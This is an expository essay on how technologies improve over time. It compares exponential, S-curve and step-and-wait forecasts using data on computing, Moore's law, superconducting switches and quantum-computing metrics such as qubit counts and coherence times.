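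Lienhard also predicted that new technologies would improve at ever faster rates. By his formula, devices invented in 1979 should have improved about five-million-fold every decade. Few technologies have come close. His most recent examples were rockets, particle accelerators, computers and chips, all famous for rapid progress, so his choice of examples probably explains much of the apparent acceleration.

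### Improvement by steps and waits

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, who study marketing and innovation, found much less regularity when they examined product performance in 23 technologies in *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004). In a later summary, they described progress as sporadic, with many periods of no improvement followed by large gains. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated for almost 20 years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, then improved enough to regain the lead.

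Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, built a forecasting model around this pattern. They called it Step And Wait. It represents a technology's performance as a staircase, flat until a better product appears, and has two parts:

- The *Step* submodel predicts the size of the next improvement. It combines the technology's own earlier steps with the steps typical of other technologies.
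- The *Wait* submodel predicts how long the next improvement will take, using past waiting times in the same way.

When a technology has only one or two past steps, both submodels rely mainly on data from other technologies, and they can make predictions even for a technology with no record. Both can also include background variables, such as the year of introduction and the number of competing technologies.

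Sood and colleagues applied the model to 25 technologies in six markets, using 804 technology-years of data (one technology-year is one year of data for one technology). Seventeen of the technologies were in computing, across desktop memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. The other eight were in lighting and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any commercial product, measured in units such as bytes per square inch for memory or dots per square inch for printers. They then forecast the last five years of each series from the earlier data and calculated the average error for each technology.

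This table gives the median of those errors across technologies, in natural logarithms. An error of 0.45 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.6, and 0.13 means a factor of about 1.14. The Bass model is an S-curve originally used for sales of new products.

| Forecast | Without background variables | With background variables |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
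| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Without background variables, the exponential model's median error was more than twice that of Step And Wait. Predicting no change at all also beat the exponential and all three S-curves. This result reflects badly on smooth curves, but it also makes Step And Wait less impressive, since predicting no change achieved most of the same improvement over the exponential.

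The two models are closer when compared on individual technologies than when compared by their medians. With background variables, Step And Wait was more accurate than the exponential for 13 technologies and less accurate for 12. Its average error across all 25 was 0.41, against 0.42 for the exponential. For five technologies, its error was zero to two decimal places, almost certainly because their performance stayed flat and it predicted no step. On the other 20, its average error was 0.51, against 0.46 for the exponential. Step And Wait is therefore better at forecasting technologies that have stalled, but it has no clear advantage for those that are still improving.

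The selected computing technologies illustrate the variation. The steps and waits are the model's averages, with steps converted from logarithms into multiples. The errors are from the versions with background variables.

| Technology | Introduced | Step | Wait in years | Exponential error | Step And Wait error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic storage | 1937 | 1.4× | 1.3 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Optical storage | 1982 | 3.6× | 10.8 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
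| Cathode-ray monitors | 1929 | 1.5× | 3.6 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| LCD monitors | 1967 | 1.6× | 3.3 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Inkjet printers | 1975 | 2.5× | 2.2 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Laser printers | 1976 | 2.3× | 5.2 | 0.96 | 1.39 |
| Fibre-optic transfer | 1977 | 8.9× | 1.9 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| Wireless transfer | 1982 | 6.2× | 2.7 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Step And Wait was more accurate for all five monitor technologies, and the exponential was more accurate for all four printer technologies. Results for memory and data transfer were mixed. Magnetic storage improved in such small and frequent steps that an exponential describes its path well. In optical storage, the typical wait between improvements was almost eleven years, so someone could study the technology for years without seeing it improve.

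Irregular steps can also change which technology is ahead. LCD monitors first passed cathode-ray monitors in resolution in 1996, but cathode-ray monitors regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Sony had kept investing in cathode-ray tubes, and Sood and colleagues suggest that their model could have helped it invest in LCDs sooner, though they make this claim in hindsight.

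### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as Moore's law. Sood and colleagues conclude that Moore's law does not generalise, and they compare growth rates with a doubling every 18 months. Almost all of their technologies improved more slowly, including magnetic storage, which took 28 months to double. But a doubling every 28 months can still be exponential, and the generalised Moore's law that Nagy and colleagues tested allows any constant rate. Sood and colleagues' evidence against the exponential shape comes from the forecasting errors, which are much more mixed than the growth rates.

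The choice of data also affects how smooth improvement looks. The best product on the market can improve only when a firm launches a better one. Suppose engineers improve a printer by 25% every year, but its maker releases a new model every four years. The laboratory record would be a smooth exponential, while the commercial record would stay flat between launches and jump by a factor of 2.4 at each one. Sood and colleagues acknowledge that they assume no minor improvements between steps. Industry-wide costs are smoother because they combine many products and factories, and a factory can become more efficient without changing what it makes.

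A flat commercial record could therefore mean that researchers are stuck, or that firms are waiting to sell what they already know how to build. The difference matters a great deal to a forecaster, because if firms are waiting, the next jump may already be in development.

The choice of metric can also produce flat periods. Sood and colleagues measured the main feature on which products in each market competed, and did not include cost. Once printed text looks sharp, customers may care more about price or speed, so a firm has little reason to increase resolution. A cost series, however, can miss improvements in quality, as it did for television sets.

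The cost datasets also over-represent technologies that lasted and improved, while Sood and colleagues tried to cover every competing technology in their six markets, including less successful ones such as magneto-optical storage. Their sample should therefore have less survivorship bias, although it still leaves out technologies that never reached the market. This difference in selection probably explains some of the difference in results, since technologies that are losing to rivals tend to attract less investment and improve less often.

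Some of the disagreement remains after these allowances. An exponential can fail a five-year test because of one flat period, even if the technology later returns to its old rate of improvement. A fit over several decades can hide flat periods that last longer than most investments. Exponentials are therefore probably more reliable for forecasting the average rate over decades than performance in a particular year. Whether a flat period counts as a plateau depends on how long it must last and how slow the improvement must be.

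### How much of the data is early

These comparisons cover many technologies but contain limited evidence about their early years. The cost series used by Nagy and colleagues run for 10 to 39 years. Each series needs production data, so none can cover the period before commercial production. A series can also start well after production began. One solar series, for example, starts in 1977, almost two decades after the first practical use of solar cells.

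The rate of progress can be quite different in the missing years. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of solar modules fell by about 10% a year after 1980. Working backwards from the 2013 price at that rate gives a cost of roughly $25 a watt in 1980, compared with $1,910 in 1956, which is an average fall of about 17% a year over the first 24 years. Wright's law would predict this faster early progress for a technology whose production starts from almost nothing. However, the calculation depends on a single early price, and solar power has been unusually successful, so it may not be typical.

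Sood and colleagues cover the early years of a technology better, because they measured performance relative to the year it was introduced. But their forecasting test covers only 2005 to 2009, by which time 22 of the 25 technologies had been on sale for at least 15 years. The exceptions were holographic and semiconductor memory, both listed as introduced in 2002, and liquid-crystal-on-silicon displays, introduced in 2004. The exponential was more accurate for the two kinds of memory, and Step And Wait was more accurate for the displays. Three technologies are too few to settle the question, and the displays had only one year of data before the test began.

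In their estimates of what drives progress, technologies with more past steps had shorter waits before the next one and only slightly smaller steps, and the difference in step size was not statistically significant. Other things being equal, this implies that improvement speeds up as a technology accumulates steps, which is closer to Foster's slow start than to a constant exponential. The evidence is suggestive at best, because technologies that improve often also accumulate more steps. The model gives each technology its own typical waiting time to separate these two effects, but the separation may be incomplete with so few technologies.

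None of the comparisons directly measures how far a technology is from its ceiling. Lienhard comes closest, because he excludes technologies once physical limits constrain them. His rule therefore applies mainly to technologies that are early in the sense of being far from those limits, where a logistic curve would also look exponential. His examples cannot show whether a technology will improve exponentially from its invention, because he starts counting only once people are motivated to improve it.

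The direct measurements include almost no software. Singh and colleagues note that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over the long periods needed to estimate a rate of improvement. The fastest-improving field in their list is a kind of software, but they estimated its rate from patents, with no long performance series to check it against.

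## The first decades of computers and chips

Performance records for computing hardware, unlike those for software, cover the early years and go back to mechanical calculators and arithmetic on paper. Whether they show exponential improvement from the start depends a lot on which machine one counts as the first.

### A common scale for clerks and computers

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared 253 devices by how many standard calculations each could do per second and what those calculations cost. On his scale, a person working by hand has a computer power of 1. That person takes about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them.

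A modern benchmark is useless for an adding machine, so Nordhaus joined several measures together:

- For early calculators, most of which could only add, he used the time an addition took.
- For computers from around the Second World War to about 1975, he used a formula that Kenneth Knight of RAND published in 1966. It combines memory size, word length, calculation time and input-output time.
- For later computers, he used standard suites of test programs.

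For cost, he spread each machine's price over its working life, allowing for interest and depreciation, and added an estimate of running costs.

Errors can build up when measures are joined in this way, so Nordhaus checked the result by timing simple additions and multiplications on a personal computer. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the 410 billion on the joined scale. But people buy computers for more than arithmetic, and economists who priced personal computers by their features found that prices in the 1990s fell only about two-thirds as fast as Nordhaus's cost of computation.

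### The break of the 1940s

Mechanical calculators spread slowly. Nordhaus estimates that inventors had built fewer than 100 working machines by 1800. The first to sell in any numbers was the arithmometer, patented in 1820, and its makers had produced only about 500 by 1865. In a 1909 comparison by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with an adding machine was six times as fast as a clerk without one. Just before the Second World War, the best machines were still only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

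This table shows how quickly the cost of computation fell, as estimated with a regression that let the trend change in 1945 and every ten years after that. The figures are Nordhaus's logarithmic rates converted into ordinary percentages.

| Period | Fall in cost per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
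| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| After 1995 | 46% | 1.1 years |

Nordhaus's best estimate for the break is 1944, although a neighbouring year would fit almost as well. He assumes that computing began in 1850, in which case its first ninety years were nearly flat and its long-run path was superexponential. But if electronic computing was a new technology that began in the 1940s, it improved quickly from the start.

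The figures for 1945 to 1975 are good evidence for an exponential start in this second sense. The changes in trend at 1955 and 1965 were smaller than their standard errors, so the data are consistent with either a constant rate over the thirty years or a gradual slowdown.

The rate of improvement fell from 36% to 19% over the four decades before 1985, then more than doubled. An observer in 1985 would have had better evidence of a slowdown, and extrapolating it would have wrongly suggested that computers were approaching a plateau. Nordhaus could not explain the earlier slowdown or date it precisely.

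How much the first electronic computers improved on earlier devices also depends on the metric. The median device of the 1940s was 94 times as fast as the median device of 1900–1939, but its calculations were only 3.6 times cheaper. In the 1950s, speed rose another 71-fold and cost fell 34-fold. Electronics made calculation much faster almost at once, but most of the savings came from later improvements. (Nordhaus's table lists the 1950s cost as $76.4, but the growth rates he derived from it match $0.764.)

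The data from before 1945 are weak. Nordhaus collected figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates of an early machine's performance can differ by a factor of three. The abacus is especially hard to rate because its speed depends so much on the user. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese champion completed addition tasks in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan took 120. The champion's speed would make the abacus about 4.5 times as fast as working by hand, but the lowest Japanese licence for abacus users required a speed only about 10% faster than working by hand. By contrast, *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) reports that Knight's data cover 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and another 63 from 1963 to 1967.

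Errors of this size do not cast doubt on the break, because a threefold error spread over a century changes the estimated annual growth rate by only about one percentage point, and the rate after 1945 was about 35 points higher. But they make it impossible to tell whether mechanical calculators improved exponentially at a low rate, in occasional jumps, or hardly at all.

### Steady or accelerating growth

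Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee reached a different conclusion about the long run in 2006. They assembled six series on how well people could store, transmit and process information, both in absolute terms and per dollar. Some go back to the nineteenth century, and each covers successive technologies. The storage series, for example, run from punched cards to optical disks. Koh and Magee treated all six trends as approximately exponential and fitted a constant growth rate to each. In a 2008 paper, *A functional approach*, they attributed information technology's faster progress compared with energy technology partly to its modular designs, which let engineers improve parts separately.

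*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, by Nagy, Farmer and two colleagues, reanalysed the same data in 2011 and rejected a constant growth rate for all six series. Koh and Magee's method assumed that each measurement deviates from the trend independently of the others. In fact the deviations were correlated, so the new analysis allowed for this. It also used a more flexible formula for performance,

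*y*(*t*) = (1 + λ(α + β*t*))^(1/λ),

where α and β set the curve's position and steepness and λ sets its shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary exponential e^(α + β*t*). If λ is negative, growth is superexponential, and the doubling time implied by the current growth rate shrinks by the same amount every year, −λ ln 2. For example, if λ is −0.1 and the doubling time is now three years, it shrinks by about 25 days a year and reaches zero after 43 years. Performance would then be infinite, which is impossible, so a trend of this kind has to break down at some point.

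Nagy and colleagues compared this curve with two other superexponential forms. A *piecewise exponential* has one constant growth rate before a certain date and another after it, much like Nordhaus's break. In a *double exponential*, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed, the growth rate grows exponentially. They scored each form by how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. The piecewise exponential scored better than the first curve on five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the first curve on four, but the differences were too small to show which form was best.

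The three forms were hard to tell apart because they nearly match over the years with data and diverge only in the future. Nagy and colleagues warned that a forecaster who allows one break in the trend has no good reason to rule out more. Unlike Nordhaus, they did not interpret the best-fitting break as a technological revolution.

The analysis conflicts with Koh and Magee only in ruling out a single growth rate for the whole record, from mechanical calculators to modern computers. It does not rule out the piecewise exponential, in which growth is exactly exponential on either side of the break. Electronic computing could still have improved at a roughly constant rate for decades.

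### Moore's five data points

Moore's law began as an extrapolation from the early stage of the integrated circuit. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points for chips developed between 1959 and 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *Semiconductor History*.

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) tracked the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. He explained that adding components to a simple chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but past a certain number, too many chips fail and the cost per component rises again. The number with the lowest cost per component was 50 in 1965. Moore expected it to keep doubling every year for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975, though he called the longer term "a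 bit more uncertain".

Moore also had evidence that the ceiling was far away. Existing methods could fit a quarter of a million components into a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch of silicon. A forecaster using the growth record alone could have badly underestimated the ceiling. *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation* (Magee, 2008) fitted a logistic curve to Moore's original data and got a ceiling below 10,000 components, but by 2008 chips had about a billion.

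The forecast's accuracy by 1975 depends on who counted the components. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) wrote that complexity had approximately doubled every year, and his latest example was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports nine doublings in the decade instead of ten. Counting one component per stored bit would give the least favourable result.

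The table below estimates the actual count for 1985 by assuming it doubled every two years after 1975, the slower rate Moore predicted that year. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* reports that a doubling time of about 24 months held for over forty years. The forecasts start from 64 components in 1965, the figure that yields Moore's 65,000.

| Year | Forecast from yearly doubling | Basis for the actual count | Actual count | Overshoot |
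|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 65,000 | Moore's account | about 65,000 | none |
| 1975 | 65,000 | Nine doublings | about 33,000 | 2× |
| 1975 | 65,000 | One component per bit | about 16,000 | 4× |
| 1985 | 67 million | Two-year doubling from 65,000 | about 2 million | 32× |
| 1985 | 67 million | Two-year doubling from 33,000 | about 1 million | 64× |

In 1975, Moore forecast "several million components" for 1985. If that means three million, the original yearly doubling would have given a figure about 22 times as high.

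These errors are not surprising for a forecast based on so little data. If component counts varied from year to year about as much as transistor costs did, Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors can be used to estimate roughly how large a miss to expect. With five years of past data, one standard deviation is a factor of nearly four after ten years and about eleven after twenty. Moore's forecast was within one standard deviation in 1975, and the same trend extended to 1985 would have missed by between one and two. His forecast was good, and he was sensible to limit it to ten years.

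### Why the doubling time lengthened

In 1975 Moore separated the growth since 1959 into three sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines for about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, meaning designs that wasted less of the chip on insulation and wiring. The three factors multiply to roughly the 65,000-fold increase that yearly doubling implies.

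Moore saw no reason for the growth in chip size or the narrowing of lines to slow down soon. But designers had nearly run out of wasted space to eliminate, and he expected at most another factor of four from doing so. Larger chips and finer lines alone had provided a little over nine doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. He predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

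Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore’s Law* gives a different reason for the revision. The early trend described dense circuits such as memories, and the new one reflected processors, which are less regular. This shift could well have contributed, but Moore's calculation explains most of the change without it.

The integrated circuit improved roughly exponentially for its first sixteen years, but more than a third of the doublings came from using space that early designs had wasted, a gain that could be made only once. Other young technologies may have similar inefficiencies. If so, their early growth rate will overstate the later one even if they are far from their limits. Mollick (2006) found that chip size, line width and technical cleverness together also explain most of the later growth in transistor counts.

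Component counts also kept growing after the improvements that once came with that growth had slowed. Ezratty (2023), in *Is there a “Moore's law” for quantum computing?*, reports that the number of transistors per chip was still growing steadily after 2020, although clock speeds had nearly stalled for about fifteen years.

### One exponential or many overlapping curves

Computers used relays (electrically operated switches) before valves (vacuum tubes), then transistors, and then chips containing many transistors. One interpretation is that computing follows a single exponential, with each technology taking over where the last left off. Magee argues for something close to this. In his account, engineers accumulate knowledge and improve performance in proportion to what they have achieved, so Moore was unknowingly extending a trend that was already 50 years old. In Nordhaus's figures, however,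 nearly all the improvement in those 50 years came in the last 20.

The other interpretation is that each technology follows its own S-curve, and only the *envelope*, the line traced by the best technology at each date, looks exponential. The invented values below show how this could happen. Each technology follows a logistic curve with a ceiling 100 times as high as the previous technology's.

| Year | Technology A | Technology B | Technology C | Best |
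|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| 5 | 36 | – | – | 36 |
| 10 | 97 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 15 | 100 | 3,600 | – | 3,600 |
| 20 | 100 | 9,700 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 25 | 100 | 10,000 | 356,000 | 356,000 |

Measuring the best technology every ten years would show perfect exponential growth of 58% a year. But technology A improves 36-fold in its first five years and less than threefold in the next five. Extrapolating from its first five years would give almost 1,300 at year ten, about 13 times the actual level. The smooth curve across technologies depends on a replacement being ready each time, and no one could be sure of that from technology A's record alone.

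The historical evidence is mixed on whether computing followed a single exponential or a separate curve for each technology. The break in the 1940s coincided with the move to electronics, which suggests separate curves. But transistors entered computers between 1953 and 1956, and Nordhaus found almost no change in the trend at 1955. This fits a single exponential better, although ten-year averages could easily hide a slowdown in valves followed by rapid gains from transistors. The two interpretations are compatible if engineers carry knowledge from one technology to the next while each device still has its own limits.

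Neither interpretation reveals much about the first years of a single technology. Koh and Magee, and later Nagy and colleagues, used only measurements that beat every earlier one. A new device enters such a series only when it overtakes the best existing device, and it may have been in development for years by then. Transistors could have improved quickly, slowly or in jumps before that point, and the series would look the same. Devices that never overtook the best existing device, including those that never reached a market, do not appear.

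### Planning to Moore's law

Chip makers eventually used Moore's law to set targets, which may partly explain its later accuracy. According to the Computer History Museum, Moore first made the prediction to interest customers in Fairchild's more complex chips, and it then became a guiding principle for the industry. The museum's history of semiconductors calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Magee disputes this explanation. He examined more than 40 long-term cases of exponential progress, with rates from about 1% to 45% a year, and found that only Moore's had been predicted. He also doubts that a similar forecast for batteries in 1965 would have produced an electric car battery small enough to hold in one hand. Effort alone does not explain the different rates either. By his figures, research spending on pharmaceuticals was similar to spending on chips in 1965 and almost twice as high in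 2004, yet drugs improved by less than 1% a year and chips by 35%.

These comparisons are good evidence that a prophecy is neither necessary nor sufficient for fast exponential progress, but they do not rule out that it had a smaller effect on chips. A shared schedule could help chipmakers and their suppliers of materials and manufacturing equipment prepare for the same generation of chips at the same time, which would make progress steadier and perhaps somewhat faster.

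The timing suggests that this effect was weaker in the early years. The cost of computation was already falling by about 35% a year before Moore's article, and Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, did not call the trend a law until the early 1970s. Targets also did not sustain the original yearly doubling after designers had used up the wasted space. Nordhaus calculated that from 1982 to 2001 computer power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law implied, so a plan for component counts cannot explain all the progress in computers.

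If planning mainly made progress steadier, the later record of chips is a poor guide to how steadily a new technology will improve, because its developers may not yet agree on a basic design, let alone have suppliers working to a common schedule.

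## Computing technologies measured in the laboratory

Chip makers had customers for almost all of the period covered by the data behind Moore's law. Other computing devices have spent years or decades in laboratories without being sold, and their records are the most direct evidence of how a technology improves before it reaches the market.

### Improvement without production

Funk and Magee found improvements in 13 technologies that had no commercial production. These improvements came from research and development rather than production experience. In *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Funk later credited new materials with most of the rapid improvements.

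Engineers can shrink a feature repeatedly, which favours steady percentage gains, whereas a better material is a single improvement that may not be followed by another for years. If most of the improvement came from new materials, each technology probably improved unevenly, and an average annual rate would hide that.

Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved, so for each one there may be several other devices that stalled after a couple of promising papers.

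Another weakness of laboratory records is that they usually cover only one property of one device. Researchers can often improve that property by neglecting others, but a product has to be good enough in every respect at once.

### IBM's Josephson computer

IBM spent almost twenty years on the Josephson junction, a device whose one outstanding property was its switching speed. Mody (2016), in *Between research and development*, reconstructs the project from company archives and conversations with people who worked on it. A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors separated by an insulating layer so thin that current can cross it without resistance. The junction can switch between this state and one with resistance, so a computer could use the two states as 0 and 1.

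In 1966 Juri Matisoo of IBM published a measurement of a junction switching in less than a nanosecond. In 1982 *National Geographic* reported that researchers at IBM, Bell Labs and elsewhere had chips that switched in seven trillionths of a second. Switching therefore became at most 140 times faster in sixteen years, or 36% a year on average. Two measurements are too few to show whether the improvement was exponential, and the first is only an upper limit.

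Effort also grew, from Matisoo working alone until 1967 to about 125 people and $20 million a year by the early 1980s. About a quarter of the money came from the US National Security Agency, which wanted a computer fast enough to break Soviet codes.

In 1980 IBM's managers asked the physicist Emerson Pugh to predict how Josephson chips and silicon chips would compare over the next 15 years. His committee estimated that a Josephson chip could eventually be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that used the same power. It also identified obstacles to mass production. For example, every switch on a Josephson chip had to reset at the end of each clock cycle, and each had a small chance of failing. Meanwhile, engineers had miniaturised silicon circuits without the overheating that many had expected when the project began.

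At the end of 1980, twelve of the fifteen members of a task force voted to cancel the project, but IBM gave it a new manager and two more years, with more emphasis on manufacturing. When Pugh repeated the comparison, the prospects looked worse. Making the switches reset reliably would require compromises that slowed them, and the memory cells seemed harder to shrink than before. IBM cancelled the project on 23 September 1983. The Japanese government funded a similar effort from 1981 to 1989 and reached the same conclusion.

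A threefold or sixfold lead is small when the rival is also improving. If silicon chips doubled in speed every two years, they would close a threefold gap in just over three years and a sixfold gap in just over five. Veterans of the project gave Mody different justifications for the cancellation. Some blamed the memory cells, some the resetting problem and some the progress of silicon. None of these would have appeared on a plot of switching speed, so a forecaster who extrapolated that plot could have predicted the junctions' speed correctly and still been wrong about whether the computer would succeed.

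Companies had already abandoned an earlier superconducting switch, the cryotron. In 1961 General Electric had a working cryotron memory circuit that was at least as sophisticated as some silicon circuits of the time. Within about a year, the company and most of its competitors had given up on cryotrons because silicon worked at room temperature and looked easier to mass-produce. Datasets that require a decade of prices omit both superconducting technologies.

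### Rose's law and the number of qubits

Josephson junctions are also used in quantum computers, which store information in *qubits*, physical systems that can be in a combination of 0 and 1. For a few kinds of problem, such as breaking common encryption schemes, a large and reliable quantum computer should be vastly faster than an ordinary one. But even a slight disturbance can corrupt a qubit. At least two metrics therefore matter, the number of qubits and their error rate, and enthusiasts have proposed exponential laws for both.

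Rose's law concerns the number of qubits in a quantum computer. In *Rose's Law for Quantum Computers* (2012), the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson recalls investing in the company D-Wave in 2003. Its founder, Geordie Rose, had one working qubit and expected a second within six months. Rose suggested that the number should then double every year, and Jurvetson named the prediction after him. Rose had fewer data points than Moore, who had five.

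D-Wave announced a machine with over 5,000 qubits in September 2020, as Jurvetson reported in *The Quantum Advantage of 17 years of Exponential Scaling* (2020). The number of qubits had doubled a little over twelve times in 17 years, or about once every 17 months. Doubling every year would have produced about 131,000 qubits. Rose's forecast was still remarkably good for one based on a single qubit.

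But D-Wave's machines are *annealers*, which search for good solutions to optimisation problems by letting the qubits settle into a low-energy state. They cannot run the algorithms that make quantum computers a threat to encryption. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) therefore treats Rose's law only as a loose upper limit on the pace of progress towards such a threat. More qubits also did not bring a clear advantage on the problems that annealers can attempt. An expert committee reported in the National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) that better methods on ordinary computers had overturned every early claim of a D-Wave speed-up.

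Most other quantum computers are *gate-based*, meaning they apply a sequence of logical operations, or gates, to their qubits. Designers could inflate the qubit count by adding error-prone qubits, so the committee compared only gate-based machines with similar error rates. The number of qubits in these machines had historically taken more than two years to double. After 2016 the number in superconducting machines may have begun to double every year, but the committee had very few data points overall and only about two years of data from the faster period.

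### The trade-off between quantity and quality

The National Academies committee found that the error rate of two-qubit quantum computers had halved every 1.5 to 2 years. But error rates were roughly ten times as high in machines with about 20 qubits, similar to those of two-qubit machines seven or eight years older. Charts of record qubit numbers and record-low error rates could therefore both show rapid progress, although no machine held both records.

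In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, Sevilla and Riedel tested for this trade-off between qubit count and error rate using a database of quantum computers that researchers had described between 2003 and mid-2020. It lists 52 qubit counts and 40 machines with both a qubit count and an error rate. Qubit counts rise over time and error rates fall, so a simple comparison would make larger machines look more accurate. Sevilla and Riedel therefore compared machines from around the same date. Those with more qubits tended to have higher error rates, and Sevilla and Riedel were 98.8% confident of the direction of this relationship. Their estimates imply a correlation of about 0.36, which allows for many exceptions.

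For the 31 superconducting machines alone, confidence in the result fell to 84.5%, and Sevilla and Riedel concluded that the finding was not robust. Differences between technologies could explain part of the overall pattern if some kinds of qubit are more accurate but harder to build in large numbers.

The database also shows how much a growth rate depends on which machines one counts. In a fit to all 40 machines, the typical number of qubits grew by about 9% a year, doubling about every eight years, and the typical error rate took more than five years to halve. The committee's doubling and halving times were much shorter. The committee compared machines of similar quality or size, whereas many papers in the database describe experiments that were not meant to set a record.

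A fair measure of progress has to combine quantity and quality. Designers can do this physically by making many unreliable qubits act together as one more reliable *logical qubit*. The leading scheme for superconducting machines, the surface code, works only if fewer than about 1% of operations fail. Sevilla and Riedel used it to define an index,

*G* = *N* × [4 log(√10 *p*/*r*) / log(*h*/*p*) + 1]^(−2),

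where *N* is the number of physical qubits, *p* is their error rate, *h* is the 1% threshold and *r* is the error rate they would accept in a logical qubit, 10^(−18). *G* estimates how many logical qubits the machine could support, and it can be a fraction.

This table applies the formula to an imaginary machine that always has 1,000 physical qubits but halves its error rate at each step.

| Error rate | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Index *G* | Growth in *G* |
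|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 460,000 | 0.002 | – |
| 0.4% | 26,500 | 0.04 | 17× |
| 0.2% | 8,400 | 0.12 | 3.2× |
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 0.25 | 2.1× |
| 0.05% | 2,300 | 0.44 | 1.7× |

If each halving takes the same time, the error rate improves exponentially throughout, but the index grows 17-fold in the first step and by less in every later one. Anyone who saw only the index would report very rapid growth and then a slowdown, both produced by the formula. Only 12 machines in the database were accurate enough to have an index, and most of the early growth in any such series will come from the formula. Sevilla and Riedel therefore warned against extrapolating the index directly.

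They extrapolated the record qubit counts and error rates of superconducting machines separately, assuming that both would keep improving exponentially, then combined the results. Their model gave a 90% chance that the index would reach 1 between early 2026 and early 2033. Breaking RSA-2048, a common encryption scheme, needs about 4,100 logical qubits, and the model's 90% range for reaching that level was mid-2039 to mid-2058. They considered the method optimistic because it ignores the trade-off between the number of qubits and their quality.

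The forecast dates also depend on the year the data start. The main forecast used data from 2007 onward. Starting in 2014, when superconducting machines with more than two qubits appeared, gave substantially earlier dates. Either year is a defensible starting point for the technology. Sevilla and Riedel thought progress might have sped up, but they had too little data to distinguish that from noise.

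### Schoelkopf's law and the lifetime of a qubit

A qubit's *coherence time* is how long it keeps its quantum state before outside disturbances destroy it. According to Schoelkopf's law, named after the physicist Rob Schoelkopf, this time grows tenfold about every three years, or doubles about every eleven months. In *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019), the mathematician Gil Kalai explains that Schoelkopf's colleagues formulated the law to describe his experimental breakthroughs, and that people only later began using it as a prediction. A rate estimated from a run of breakthroughs is likely to be too high.

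Later progress was slower but still fast. Around 2000, superconducting qubits kept their states for a few nanoseconds. A decade later about a microsecond was typical, and by 2021 good devices lasted 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds. They had improved roughly 100,000 times in two decades, or tenfold every four years. At the rate in Schoelkopf's law, coherence times would have reached tens of milliseconds by 2021, about a hundred times longer. These figures mix typical devices with some of the best, so the actual pace in the second decade was probably a little slower. Even so, this is one of the better examples of a laboratory technology that improved at a roughly constant percentage rate for a long time.

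Some of the improvement came from new materials, as Funk's account predicts. Replacing niobium with tantalum in part of a common type of qubit made it hold its quantum state two to three times as long.

Coherence time can also improve without making a better computer. A record-setting qubit in 2021 oscillated about 30 times more slowly than the usual kind. It stayed coherent much longer, but completed hardly any more oscillations in that time. Longer coherence is useful for storing information, but computation depends more on how many operations can be done before coherence is lost.

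Kalai predicted that Schoelkopf's law would fail because noise puts a fundamental limit on the quality of qubits and gates. He argued for this limit from the theory of computational complexity, and thought the best devices of 2019 were already close to it. He expected progress to stop before quantum computers could correct their own errors or achieve *quantum supremacy*, the ability to do a calculation that no ordinary computer could feasibly do. This is a much stronger claim than that tenfold gains would take four years instead of three. The slower pace is consistent with his prediction, but ordinary engineering difficulty would explain it just as well.

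### Neven's law and the comparison with ordinary computers

Hartmut Neven, the head of Google's quantum computing laboratory, made the boldest of the three claims when he said in May 2019 that quantum computers were gaining on ordinary ones at a doubly exponential rate. In doubly exponential growth, the exponent itself doubles at each step, as in the sequence 4, 16, 256, 65,536.

Quanta Magazine's *A New Law to Describe Quantum Computing’s Rise?* describes the observation behind the claim. In December 2018, Google researchers could reproduce a calculation by their best quantum chip on a laptop. In January they needed a powerful desktop computer to reproduce the results of an improved chip, and by February they needed a million processors on Google's server network.

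Neven multiplied two exponential effects. A quantum computer becomes exponentially harder to simulate by brute force as it gains qubits. Four qubits correspond to 16 ordinary bits, and each additional qubit doubles that number. He also said that Google's chips were improving exponentially, as falling error rates allowed engineers to build larger processors.

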